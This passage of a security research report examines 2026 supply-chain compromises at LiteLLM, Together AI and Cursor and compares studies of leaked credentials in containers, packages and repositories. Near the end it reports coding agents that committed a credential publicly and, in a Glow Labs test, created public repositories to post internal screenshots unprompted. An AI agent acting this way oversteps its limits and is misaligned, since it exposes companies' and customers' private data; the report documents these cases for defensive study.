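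The finding of no misuse is more reliable for Mac apps than for Windows apps. Apple has to notarize a Mac app before it will open normally, so OpenAI could check a complete list of what had been notarized in its name. There is no similar central list of everything signed with a Windows certificate, so for Windows, "no evidence" probably means only that nobody had come across a fake app.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

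LiteLLM is an open-source library, run by a company of the same name, that lets a program call models from many AI providers through a single interface. An attacker who breaks into a computer running it can often find API keys for several providers. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts the library's lifetime downloads at more than 480 million.

The first mistake was in the script that LiteLLM's pipeline used to scan its code with Trivy, a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. JFrog found that the script installed whatever version of Trivy was newest, without verifying a checksum.

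On March 19, the attackers published a malicious release of the Trivy scanner and, as in the tj-actions incident, moved the tags of the project's GitHub action to point to it. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious scanner on March 24. The scanner stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The code searched each computer that ran it for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent what it found to an address made to look like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

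The AI company FutureSearch reported the LiteLLM package to PyPI before LiteLLM itself raised the alarm. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the project owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the package author's accounts as well.

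It is unclear exactly how the token was stolen. Snyk says the theft happened on a GitHub Actions machine. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says LiteLLM's normal release pipeline runs on CircleCI, a different service, and calls the exact machine and channel unconfirmed. LiteLLM says only that it believes Trivy was the origin. The unpinned scanner is therefore the likely cause, but this is unproven. There is stronger evidence that the attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly, because those versions had no matching releases in LiteLLM's repository.

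Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected. The company builds that image from a list of exact dependency versions, so the image did not include the new release from PyPI. LiteLLM had not pinned the version of a tool in its own pipeline in the same way, though a bad version there could do more damage.

### The hardening after March

LiteLLM responded by stopping all releases, replacing the maintainers' credentials and bringing in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It compared its earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the source code in its repository and found them clean. On March 30 it released version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt pipeline called CI/CD v2, which had isolated environments and stronger checks before release. It also began signing its container images so that customers could verify where they came from.

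In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM planned to limit what each package in the build could reach, use fewer sensitive environment variables, switch to short-lived credentials and audit releases. In April, LiteLLM (2026) reported that it had started paying outsiders who reported security flaws and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had audited its gateway product.

Most of these measures addressed the March attack well. With fewer secrets near third-party code, a compromised scanner can expose less, and a stolen short-lived publishing credential is of little use the next day. But the measures mainly protected the build from outside code. They did much less to stop someone who could log in as a LiteLLM staff member and control what the build published.

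### How the October release happened

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The investigation by Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it back almost five months:

- May 27: a configuration file containing a master key goes into a public LiteLLM repository. The key opens a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for managing AI agents. Staff soon notice, overwrite the commit and mark the exposed keys for revocation. Nobody revokes the master key.
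- October 10: an intruder uses the key to enter the Agent Platform and takes a GitHub token stored there. The token belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gives access to every repository.
- October 10 to 21: the intruder uses this access to collect more secrets from LiteLLM's internal pipelines, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.
- Week of October 19: LiteLLM relaxes its rule for approving releases, because it temporarily wants to release more often. Until then an authorized engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Now any two engineers can do both.
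- October 21, 11:40 UTC: the intruder has pointed the release system at a malicious repository. One stolen token starts the release and another approves it, and the pipeline publishes 1.107.0 to PyPI and the container registries.
- October 21, about 13:00 UTC: LiteLLM notices. It freezes the release on PyPI by 13:23 and removes the container images by 14:20, after some delay in waking the people who had access to that registry.

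The company had 136 days in which it could have stopped all this by revoking one key. Overwriting the commit was not enough, because GitHub can still show the old commit at its own address, which Jensen and Wang link to in their report.

The second big mistake was giving the Agent Platform the organization owner's personal GitHub login token. The platform needed a token only so that agents could propose code changes, and a separate account with narrow permissions would have been enough for that. This kind of login token comes from GitHub's command-line tool after the user has passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub doesn't ask its holder for a second proof of identity, even before sensitive changes.

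Jensen and Wang call the Agent Platform an experimental project. On May 26, the day before the key leaked, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and its chief technology officer, Jaffer, told users it was "our biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*, a post that also announced security improvements. Both descriptions may be fair. Companies in a hurry to launch new projects often give them broad permissions because these are quick to set up. The Agent Platform got such permissions outside the pipeline that LiteLLM had spent the spring securing.

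The malicious version of LiteLLM stole credentials and could load remote-control tools. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, cites the security firm SafeDep's finding that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Neely also notes that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed it. LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organization and began revoking all its tokens.

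### Why the hardening did not stop it

In its October 30 post, LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. That is the main difference from March, when the attackers used a stolen token to bypass the pipeline. The rebuilt pipeline was harder to bypass, so the October attacker went through it using the logins of real staff. As a result, the malicious release carried the signature that LiteLLM had introduced after March to reassure customers.

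Some of the new controls did work. Jensen and Wang write that the intruder first tried to get the change to the release system approved in the normal way, but failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes there. The intruder then used the owner's token to turn off those restrictions, which left more traces, but nobody reacted to them in time.

The relaxed approval rule mattered less than it seems to from the timeline. Although two stolen engineer tokens could satisfy the new rule but not the old one, Jensen and Wang point out that the holder of the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule without help from the company. They think the intruder used the separate tokens to be less conspicuous. Under the old rule, the attack would have been easier to notice and perhaps slower, but probably still possible.

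A single account could override LiteLLM's code review, release approval and release system settings, so these controls were not independent. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of that account were inaccurate or incomplete, and this claim doesn't fit the timeline well. An independent control would be one that the GitHub owner cannot change from GitHub, such as a publishing approval enforced by PyPI or by a separate company account.

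Since then, LiteLLM has replaced its stored signing key, a secret that could leak, with keyless signing, in which the pipeline gets a short-lived certificate for each signature. Keyless signing would not have exposed the October release as a fake, because the signature would have correctly identified LiteLLM's own pipeline as the signer.

An outside audit didn't catch the problem either. On September 8, more than three months after the master key became public, LiteLLM (2026) announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent auditor's assessment of a company's security controls. Auditors for such reports mostly test a sample of a company's procedures over a past period, so they could easily miss a single unrevoked key for an experimental tool.

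xAI, a frontier lab, made the same mistake of leaving a known leak open. On March 2, 2025, the security company GitGuardian detected an xAI API key in a `.env` file in a public repository and automatically emailed the employee who had put it there. GitGuardian sent hundreds of such warnings at the time and didn't follow up on this one. Philippe Caturegli, an independent researcher, found the key two months later. BeyondMachines reports that the key remained valid until April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The key gave access to internal models, some apparently fine-tuned (given extra training) on private data from SpaceX and Tesla.

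Leaked keys often stay valid for long periods, but xAI and LiteLLM failed at different points. At xAI, the warning went to one person, and there is no sign that it reached anyone responsible for security. A better scanner might have helped there. LiteLLM's team already knew it had to revoke the leaked keys but missed one, which a scanner would not have prevented. The team needed someone to confirm that each key no longer worked.

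### Together AI's coding agent

Together AI rents out computing power and runs other companies' openly available models for customers. On November 21, 2026, it announced in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts customers had submitted in June and July had leaked. The leak happened because an AI coding agent had put a credential into one of the company's public GitHub repositories.

Together AI had collected samples of requests to three Chinese models for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company's coding agent was working on a public project called xorl when it committed a credential that opened the private repository. Together AI's automated scanning found the credential and the company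 reverted the commit, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* gives the same cause and result.

The intruder then searched the prompts for more credentials and tested the ones they found. People sometimes paste passwords and keys into prompts, so a collection of prompts can contain other companies' secrets. Five of the tested credentials were decoys planted by Dragos, an industrial security firm. Between July and November, Dragos had sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing decoy credentials and tracking links, to see whether any would resurface.

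This case is better documented than most because the decoys let somebody outside Together AI see the stolen credentials in use. Usually only the company knows what an intruder did with stolen data, and outsiders have to take its word. The decoys provide less information about the real customers in the sample. When Together AI announced the leak, it had not finished checking whether the prompts contained working credentials or personal data. It said it understood that the samples had since been deleted, which is hard for anyone to verify.

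The coding agent could only leak a credential it was able to read, and a person can make the same mistake, as the employee at xAI did. Most of Together AI's remedies apply whether a person or an agent is writing the code. It is moving to credentials with narrow permissions or short lifetimes, and to access without stored keys where possible. It now checks every pull request (a proposed code change) for credentials, and by default it no longer retains prompts from new accounts. Only its fourth change, to its rules for using coding agents, is specifically about AI.

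The check on pull requests may come too late for a public project. On GitHub, a pull request to a public repository is public, so outsiders can read a credential in it while the check is still running. Push protection avoids this by blocking the code before it reaches GitHub, but only for the types of credential it recognizes. Together AI's own scanner had worked as intended, but someone copied the key first.

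### Credentials in the records agents leave behind

Together AI's stored prompts are one example of a wider problem. An AI agent that works on a company's systems often needs passwords and keys, so a full record of the agent's inputs will contain them. Companies keep such records for debugging, billing and training, and often protect them less than they protect a password store.

In November 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, had an incident that began with an exposed access key, according to a blog post by Foma (2026). Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, and it became exposed on Fireworks' side. An attacker used it to copy a store of coding-agent session records that the two companies shared. A small number of the records, relating to fewer than 0.01% of customers, still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's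 internal systems. The attacker then placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's users download extensions. Up to 5,000 people could have received it in about eleven hours. Foma is summarizing Cursor's own update, so the details are second-hand.

Foma also describes a case that resembles the stale denylists of packaging tools. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can export a user's profile. The exporter excluded the obvious places for secrets, such as `.env` files, logs and session transcripts. But it included the files where Hermes saved failed requests, and these contained the access token in plain text. Foma found seven such files in one installation, each with a working token.

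LiteLLM had a similar fault before either attack on it. On March 18, 2026, it reported that a logging function could record customers' whole requests, including API keys. Administrators could then see the keys in the spending logs, and so could anyone with access to a connected monitoring system. The attackers don't appear to have used this fault.

Foma says Cursor's response includes scanning the stored records, but scanning finds a credential only after it has been saved. Foma argues for removing credentials before saving anything. That is better where it works, but it relies on software recognizing every kind of secret in free text, and in Cursor's case the software evidently missed some. Keeping fewer records is cruder and more reliable, but companies lose data they want for debugging and training.

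### The incidents compared

The table lists LiteLLM's two incidents separately because they had different causes.

| Incident | First mistake | Step that turned it into harm | Control missing or switched off | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | A signing workflow used a floating tag and accepted brand-new packages | The workflow ran a malicious Axios version while it had access to the Mac signing certificate | Release-age delay, commit hash | Probably no theft; new certificate and forced update for Mac users |
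| OpenAI, May 2026 | Signing certificates were within reach of ordinary employee devices | Two devices installed malicious TanStack packages, and the malware entered internal repositories | Release-age delay, not yet installed on those devices | Some credentials stolen; new certificates for all platforms |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The pipeline installed the newest Trivy without checking it | The malicious scanner probably took a stored PyPI token | Fixed version and checksum, short-lived publishing credential | Two malicious versions on PyPI for about 40 minutes |
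| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A master key went into a public repository | Nobody revoked it, and it led to the GitHub owner's token | Revocation, narrow token permissions, approval from the office device | A malicious version on PyPI for about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Together AI, November 2026 (disclosed) | A coding agent committed a credential to a public repository | An outsider used it before the company acted | A check before the code became public, narrow or short-lived credential | Customer prompts copied |

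In the last four incidents, the company already had a version of the missing control somewhere or had decided to introduce it. OpenAI was partway through installing the release-age delay. LiteLLM pinned exact versions for its container image but not for its scanner, and by October it had a list of keys to revoke and an approval device in the office. Together AI had a scanner, but it ran after the code was public. In each case, the company could have truthfully answered "yes" if a security questionnaire had asked whether it had such controls. It would have been more useful to ask which computers, keys and projects the controls did not yet cover.

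## Scans of public packages, container images and repositories

Security companies and a few university groups have scanned large amounts of published software to see how often it contains private material. Nearly all of them looked for credentials, which are easier for a program to recognize than leaked source code. Many keys start with a fixed prefix, and a scanner can often check whether a key works by sending a harmless request to the company that issued it.

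The results depend heavily on how strictly each group checked its matches. A raw match is any string that looks like a credential. Most groups then filter out obvious example credentials and test data. The strictest count includes only live credentials, meaning those the issuing service still accepted when researchers tried them.

### Container images

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) is the usual baseline. It analyzed 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, and from 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5% of the images. About 94% of the secrets were private keys (52,107, compared with 3,158 API secrets). A private key lets its holder impersonate the server it belongs to, but no issuing company can confirm whether the key is in use. The researchers therefore searched the internet for servers that identified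 themselves with the leaked keys, and found 275,269.

For *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) of the security company Binarly scanned more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts. They favored popular accounts, Fortune 500 companies and organizations that invite reports of security flaws, and included the personal accounts of people who work on those organizations' code. They opened every version of every image layer by layer, so they could recover files that a later layer had hidden. They found 98,816 distinct candidate secrets, more than half of them login tokens from seven files of application data. Of the candidates that their tools could test, 199 were live, including 81 keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic services.

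One of the 199, a token in an image, gave administrative access to 27 organizations on Terraform, a tool companies use to create and delete cloud servers. Two others were GitHub tokens with no expiry date, in development images for the Apache projects Doris and Impala. An attacker could have used them to change source code or build pipelines wherever the tokens' owners had write access.

Pagani and Ivanov also repeated the search for private keys in use and matched 583 keys to about 200,000 servers. Two factory keys that manufacturers put in whole lines of network devices accounted for about 80,000 of these servers. Large server counts like this one, and perhaps the 275,269 in the earlier study, reflect manufacturers reusing keys more than how often people pack private files by mistake.

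The most widely reported figure came from Flare, a company that monitors the internet for leaked data. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, searched images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 for 15 types of secret and found 10,456 images with at least one. After dropping the less severe findings, Morag was left with 205 accounts and linked 101 of them to companies. Nearly 4,000 of the exposed keys were for AI services. Morag doesn't say how many images Flare scanned, so the share containing secrets is unknown. The report mentions validating the secrets but doesn't describe testing them against the services that issued them, so 10,456 is probably closer to a count of images with filtered matches than of images with live keys.

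Raw counts of scanner matches can greatly overstate how many credentials public images expose. For *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned the 52,895 images that other software depends on most, which account for 84.7% of all recorded Docker Hub downloads. TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, flagged 76.9% of the images. The team read a random sample of 1,100 of TruffleHog's matches and found three plausible credentials. The rest were false positives such as package checksums, system files, test data and placeholders.

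The median image had 13 matches. If about 0.3% of matches are real, as that sample suggests, such an image has roughly a 3% or 4% chance of containing a credential, though the sample's margin of error widens this to about 1% to 10%. The 8.5% baseline is within that range, but 76.9% is far above it. Security Affairs' *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub* reports that Cybernews found secrets in 54% of 10,178 images. I would treat any figure that high as a count of raw matches until somebody checks a sample by hand.

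### Packages on npm and PyPI

Truffle Security, the company behind the secret scanner TruffleHog, scanned every published version of the 100,000 most popular npm packages. It found at least one verified secret in 3,200 packages. The secrets included database logins and keys to cloud services. "Verified" normally means that TruffleHog tried the credential and it worked, but the company also writes that "many" of the secrets were active, so some may not have been.

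A public counter on secure.software, a site that lists security issues in packages, shows a much lower rate, with service credentials in 16 of the top 10,000 npm packages (0.16%) and in none of the top 1,000. The gap is probably due in part to old versions, which Truffle Security counted. Developers who notice a key in a release usually publish a clean one, but npm keeps serving the old release. A company that wants to know whether it has ever leaked a key therefore needs to search its old releases too.

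In 2023, GitGuardian and the developer Tom Forbes searched about 450,000 PyPI projects, essentially the whole registry. They found 3,938 different secrets in 2,922 projects, or about 0.65% of those searched, and 768 of the secrets were live.

### Public code on GitHub

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the largest count of all. In 2025 the company found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public GitHub commits (recorded changes to code), or about 15 per thousand. That year, 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored exposed at least one secret.

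Most of the 28.65 million are filtered matches. GitGuardian counts a string directly if its format is distinctive, applies an extra check to noisier types and removes likely false positives with a machine-learning filter. It improved the filter for this edition and recounted every year back to 2021, which lowered the 2024 total from the 23.8 million reported by Cloud Native Now (2025) to about 21 million. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets for 2024, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. GitHub's count may include private repositories, which GitGuardian's public count leaves out.

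GitGuardian stresses that the number of leaked secrets rose by 34% in a year, its largest jump so far, but commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. This suggests that leaks are growing because developers as a group are writing far more code, some of it with AI agents, and not because they are getting more careless.

GitGuardian found a secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, almost six times the public share. These repositories belong to organizations that use its scanner, which may not be typical, but a higher rate is plausible because people take less care with code they expect only colleagues to read. This matters for accidental releases, since a private folder that ends up in a public package is more likely to contain a password than code written for the public. GitGuardian also found thousands of company-run code servers and image registries that anyone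 could open without logging in. It found secrets in 12% of the repositories on the code servers and in 18% of the images. About 10,000 of the 80,000 credentials it found there were live.

### AI companies

Only one large study covers AI companies specifically. The cloud security firm Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65% of the remaining companies, or about 30, had leaked a verified secret. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) credits the report to the researchers Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

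Wiz searched more places than most scanners do, including the full history of each repository, deleted copies of repositories, pipeline logs, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 listed members. At another, which Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models. Several employees there had also leaked keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, which exposed the training data of many private models.

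GitGuardian's figure for ordinary public repositories suggests that Wiz's 65% is not high. If each repository independently has a 5.6% chance of containing a secret, a company with 18 repositories has a 65% chance of having at least one. The comparison is crude, because Wiz counted only verified secrets, which should lower its figure, and also searched personal accounts, which should raise it. Wiz's study shows that most leading AI companies had leaked at least one working secret, which is serious when the secret gives access to a store of models. It doesn't show that they leak more than other software companies of similar size.

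Wiz doesn't list the companies that leaked, so the result can't be applied to any particular frontier lab. The list of companies scanned also covers only private ones, so it omits labs owned by publicly traded companies, such as Google DeepMind.

### Website code and source maps

A website's scripts are build artifacts too, and they can contain any key that the bundler inserted. The security company Intruder scanned about 5 million web applications and found more than 42,000 tokens in their JavaScript, or about eight per thousand applications (Lagonsin, 2026, *Intruder uncovers 42,000 leaked tokens in web apps*). Gorijala cites a crawl of 10 million web pages that found 1,748 credentials, or fewer than one per five thousand pages. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Intruder looked for 334 types of secret, the crawl covered 14 service providers, and an application can have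 many pages.

There appears to be no published count of source maps in npm packages, the type of leak that hit Claude Code. The closest study, *Insecure Ingredients?* (Swierzy, Ohm and Meier, 2025), used source maps to identify the third-party libraries on websites. The researchers visited the home pages of the top 100,000 internet domains daily for six weeks from November 2024 and downloaded each source map that a script pointed to. They found 24,758 different bundles with a usable map.

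Public source maps are therefore common on popular websites. The number can't be converted into a share of sites, because one site may have several bundles and may replace them during the six weeks. It also combines maps that contain the full source text with those that contain only file paths, because the team needed only the paths. Many of the libraries named in the paths were private packages that the companies had never published, so even the paths revealed internal information.

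Scanning for leaked source code is harder than scanning for credentials because a program can test whether a key works but not whether the owner of a source file meant to publish it. Many npm packages are open source and include their source maps on purpose. To produce a useful count, a scan would have to identify packages whose source is not otherwise public, then check each map for source text. Both steps seem feasible, and scanning the few hundred most popular closed-source command-line tools would be more informative about the risk to AI labs than scanning another million GitHub commits.

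### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Scan | Sample | What counted as a secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 container images | Filtered match | 8.5% of images |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 52,895 most-used images | Raw match | 76.9% of images |
| Morag (Flare) | Images uploaded in one month | Probably filtered match | 10,456 images, no rate |
| Pagani and Ivanov (Binarly) | Over 90,000 chosen accounts | Live | 199 credentials, about 1 per 450 accounts |
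| Truffle Security | Top 100,000 npm packages, all versions | Verified | 3.2% of packages |
| GitGuardian, PyPI | About 450,000 projects | Filtered match, a fifth of them live | 0.65% of projects |
| GitGuardian, GitHub | Public repositories monitored in 2025 | Filtered match | 5.6% of repositories |
| Wiz | Forbes AI 50 | Verified | 65% of companies |

The rates in the last column use different units, which partly explains why Docker Hub has both the highest rate and one of the lowest. A company has many repositories and a package has many versions, so a rate per company will be higher than a rate per repository even if everyone is equally careful.

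The samples also differ. Binarly picked accounts where a leak would do the most damage. Kapelinski and colleagues took only the latest version of each of the most widely used images. Flare took whatever was new, which would include many hobby projects.

The validity test probably makes the biggest difference, and a stricter test is not always more accurate. Live counts miss private keys, ordinary passwords and credentials for any service the scanner can't test. GitGuardian, which sells a product for handling such secrets, says that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical can't be tested automatically. A live credential can also be harmless, for example if it opens only a test account. The true number of dangerous leaks in a sample usually lies between the live count and the filtered count, which can be far apart.

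GitGuardian, Truffle Security, Flare, Wiz, Intruder and Binarly all sell security products or services, so alarming figures are good advertising for them. This doesn't seem to have pushed every figure upward. Binarly's researchers criticized earlier work for seeking large headline counts and published the smallest number in the table. The largest percentage came from a university team, which explained why it shouldn't be relied on. The sales motive is more evident in what companies leave out, such as the number of images Flare searched.

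The figures for packages are the most relevant to a lab that wants a working estimate of its own risk. Between one in a thousand and one in thirty popular npm packages have contained a credential, depending on how far back one looks. A lab that publishes dozens of packages, each with hundreds of versions, should expect to publish one at some point unless something in its pipeline prevents it.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

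GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as live in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so only about one in twelve of those still working had stopped during the year. At that rate, half of the secrets that worked in January 2026 would still work almost eight years later.

GitGuardian's figures by year of leak suggest that owners who revoke a leaked credential usually do so early. About 23% of the secrets from 2025 had stopped working by the retest, compared with 36% of those from 2022, which had been exposed for three more years. The sample includes only credentials that GitGuardian could test and that worked when it first found them, so it excludes any that owners revoked within minutes. Most of the credentials in the sample still worked when retested, a result that has held in two successive retests.

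Flare's study, which is often misquoted, found a similar pattern. About 25% of developers removed the secret from the image or its description within a day or two, but in most of those cases the credential still worked. According to Flare's own summary, 75% failed to revoke the keys, which doesn't quite match. The University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* (2025) reports the same habit in mobile apps. David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl studied 10,331 Android and iPhone apps and found that developers often removed secrets from later versions but forgot to revoke them.

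People sometimes delete a leaked key without revoking it, partly because revoking it can take down a working service. The same key may be stored in several repositories, container images and pipeline settings, and if one copy is missed when the key is replaced, the service that uses it fails. Deleting the visible copy feels like a fix and doesn't carry that risk.

Warning the owner of a leak often doesn't help. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies either failed to reach anyone or got no reply. In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates,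 and they revoked all of them. Revocation by the issuer seems to be the most dependable remedy in these studies because it doesn't require the owner to respond.

Credentials that expire automatically avoid most of this, but not all. Pagani and Ivanov found images containing tokens that GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub, issues to a pipeline for the length of one job. The pipelines had published the images before the jobs ended, so anyone watching for new images could briefly have taken a working token. Each new build exposed another one. A scan months later would find only expired tokens and miss the problem.

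### Files and mechanisms that recur

The `.env` file turns up repeatedly, and Flare found that it often got into an image when the build copied the whole project directory. One such file can hold dozens of credentials, which helps explain why 42% of the exposed images Flare found contained five or more.

A less familiar file is `.git/config`, which stores settings in the folder where Git, the version-control tool, keeps a project's history. A pipeline that fetches code from a private repository may save the access token in that file. npm always leaves out Git's folder, but Docker includes it by default. Binarly found GitLab job tokens in `.git/config` files, and a permanent token to a large semiconductor company's private code.

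Other secrets were outside ordinary files. Developers sometimes write a key directly into the build instructions, and Docker Hub displays it with the image's description, even if the finished image doesn't contain it. Binarly also found a GitHub token inside a JAR, the archive format for Java programs, which the project had been distributing since January 2025. The token gave administrative access to 45 repositories. A scanner that doesn't unpack archives within archives would have missed it.

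Configuration files for AI tools are a newer source of leaked secrets. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside services, and each connection usually needs a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 were still valid. According to Wiz, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs leaked one of its own enterprise keys this way.

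Many leaks came from accounts that the company didn't control. Flare traced a Fortune 500 company's secrets to a Docker Hub account that probably belonged to an employee or contractor and had no identifying information. The registry of a major national bank's chief software architect publicly exposed more than 430 images, several of which contained AI keys. Allowlists for a company's published packages and scanners on its own repositories don't cover images that contractors upload to personal accounts.

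## Surveys and tests: why the mistakes happen and how well checks catch them

Learning how a password ended up in a public file requires asking the people involved, because a scan shows only that it is there. In *Pushed by Accident*, Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 109 developers in autumn 2021, 50 of them freelancers from the job site Upwork and 59 from GitHub. The following summer they interviewed 14 developers who had been through a leak.

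Of the 109 respondents, 33 (30.3%) said that a secret had leaked in one of their projects. This figure is rough. The researchers invited 5,310 GitHub users and got 59 usable answers from them, and people who had experienced a leak may have been more willing to reply. But anyone who had leaked a key without noticing would have answered no.

In *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) sorted 779 questions that developers asked between 2008 and 2021 on three Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, into 27 kinds of difficulty. The questions show where developers get stuck, but not how often secrets leak.

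### Why developers leak secrets

Eight of the 14 interviewees told Krause and colleagues that they had used no safeguards before their leak, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as three. Typically, somebody wrote a key directly into the code or forgot to list a file of passwords in `.gitignore`. Four interviewees said that the developers responsible, especially new ones, hadn't understood what a leak could lead to.

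Ignore rules also confuse people who do try to use them. Basak and colleagues counted 85 questions about hiding secrets from the repository, and 14 more from developers who wanted Git to ignore a file they had already committed. Git applies `.gitignore` only to files it isn't yet tracking, so the order of steps matters:

```
git add .                      # .env goes in with everything else
git commit -m "First version"
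echo ".env" >> .gitignore      # no effect: Git already tracks .env
git rm --cached .env           # stops tracking it, keeps the local copy
```

A developer who stops after the third line gets no warning, and the next password added to `.env` can also go into the repository. Even the fourth line leaves the old version in the project's history.

Correctly ignoring the file can break a deployed program, because the program still needs its passwords and the ignored file is missing if the server fetches the code from the repository. Developers asked most often about how to store secrets for deployed programs, with 149 questions. Another 34 questions came from developers whose deployments had failed because of faulty configuration. Committing the password works at once, while leaving it out produces an error, so developers have an incentive to make the less secure choice, as they do when choosing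 denylists over allowlists.

Tools for storing secrets exist, but almost all the interviewees complained about the time and money needed to adopt them, including changing existing projects. Some people go around tools that slow them down. One interviewee described a colleague creating a repository outside the organization, perhaps under a personal account. Scans keep finding company secrets in such repositories. In the survey, 55% of developers mentioned keeping secrets outside the code, but only 15% mentioned scanning or other monitoring, and 6% mentioned credentials that expire or that they replace regularly. Developers answered in free text, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

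Cleaning up is harder than it looks. Git keeps every earlier version of a file, so deleting a password in a new commit leaves it readable in the old one. Removing it completely means rewriting the history, after which every colleague has to replace their own copy. Basak and colleagues found 81 questions about this, a growing share of the total, and 46% of them had no accepted answer. (The share for all questions was 44%. Some people never bother to mark an answer as accepted, so this overstates how many were left without help.)

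Much of that effort goes into the wrong task, because only revoking a leaked credential makes it harmless. Ten of the 14 interviewees revoked or replaced the leaked secret, and three did neither.

Fear of punishment makes this worse. One survey respondent said a project leader had dismissed an entire team after a leak, suspecting one member. Krause and colleagues think such reactions discourage people from reporting leaks, and one of their interviewees had handled a leak without telling anyone. By declining to blame an individual for the Claude Code leak, Cherny probably also made it more likely that somebody would report the next one.

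### Coding agents

Both studies cover a time when people wrote nearly all code by hand. GitGuardian has since found that in 2025, public commits listing Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at about twice the rate of all public commits. The overall rate was about 15 secrets per thousand commits, so the rate for commits co-authored by Claude Code would be about 30.

Switching to an agent doesn't necessarily double a developer's risk. People may use agents more for new projects that connect to many outside services and so need more keys, and an agent's commits may contain more code. Beginners may also explain the gap. More than half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first public commit that year, and GitGuardian doesn't say how many of them relied on agents. The gap could also be understated, because agent-written commits without a co-author label count toward the baseline.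 A fair test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without an agent.

Cases where researchers can see how the agent caused the leak are better evidence than the ratio. In one, Together AI's agent committed a credential. Two larger cases came to light in autumn 2026.

#### Screenshots in public repositories

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found the screenshots in more than 900 repositories belonging to developers at over 300 organizations, including one frontier AI lab that Glow Labs did not name. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records and unreleased features.

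Developers often ask a coding agent to prove that a visual fix works, and the natural proof is a screenshot attached to the pull request. GitHub accepts such attachments only through a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them. Developers at about a third of the affected organizations were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots this way. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

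Glow Labs reproduced the behavior with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach its pictures from the private repository, so it created a public one. This single test shows that an agent can publish internal material without an attacker or an instruction to do so, but not how often agents do this. People may also have uploaded some of the 13,000 images themselves.

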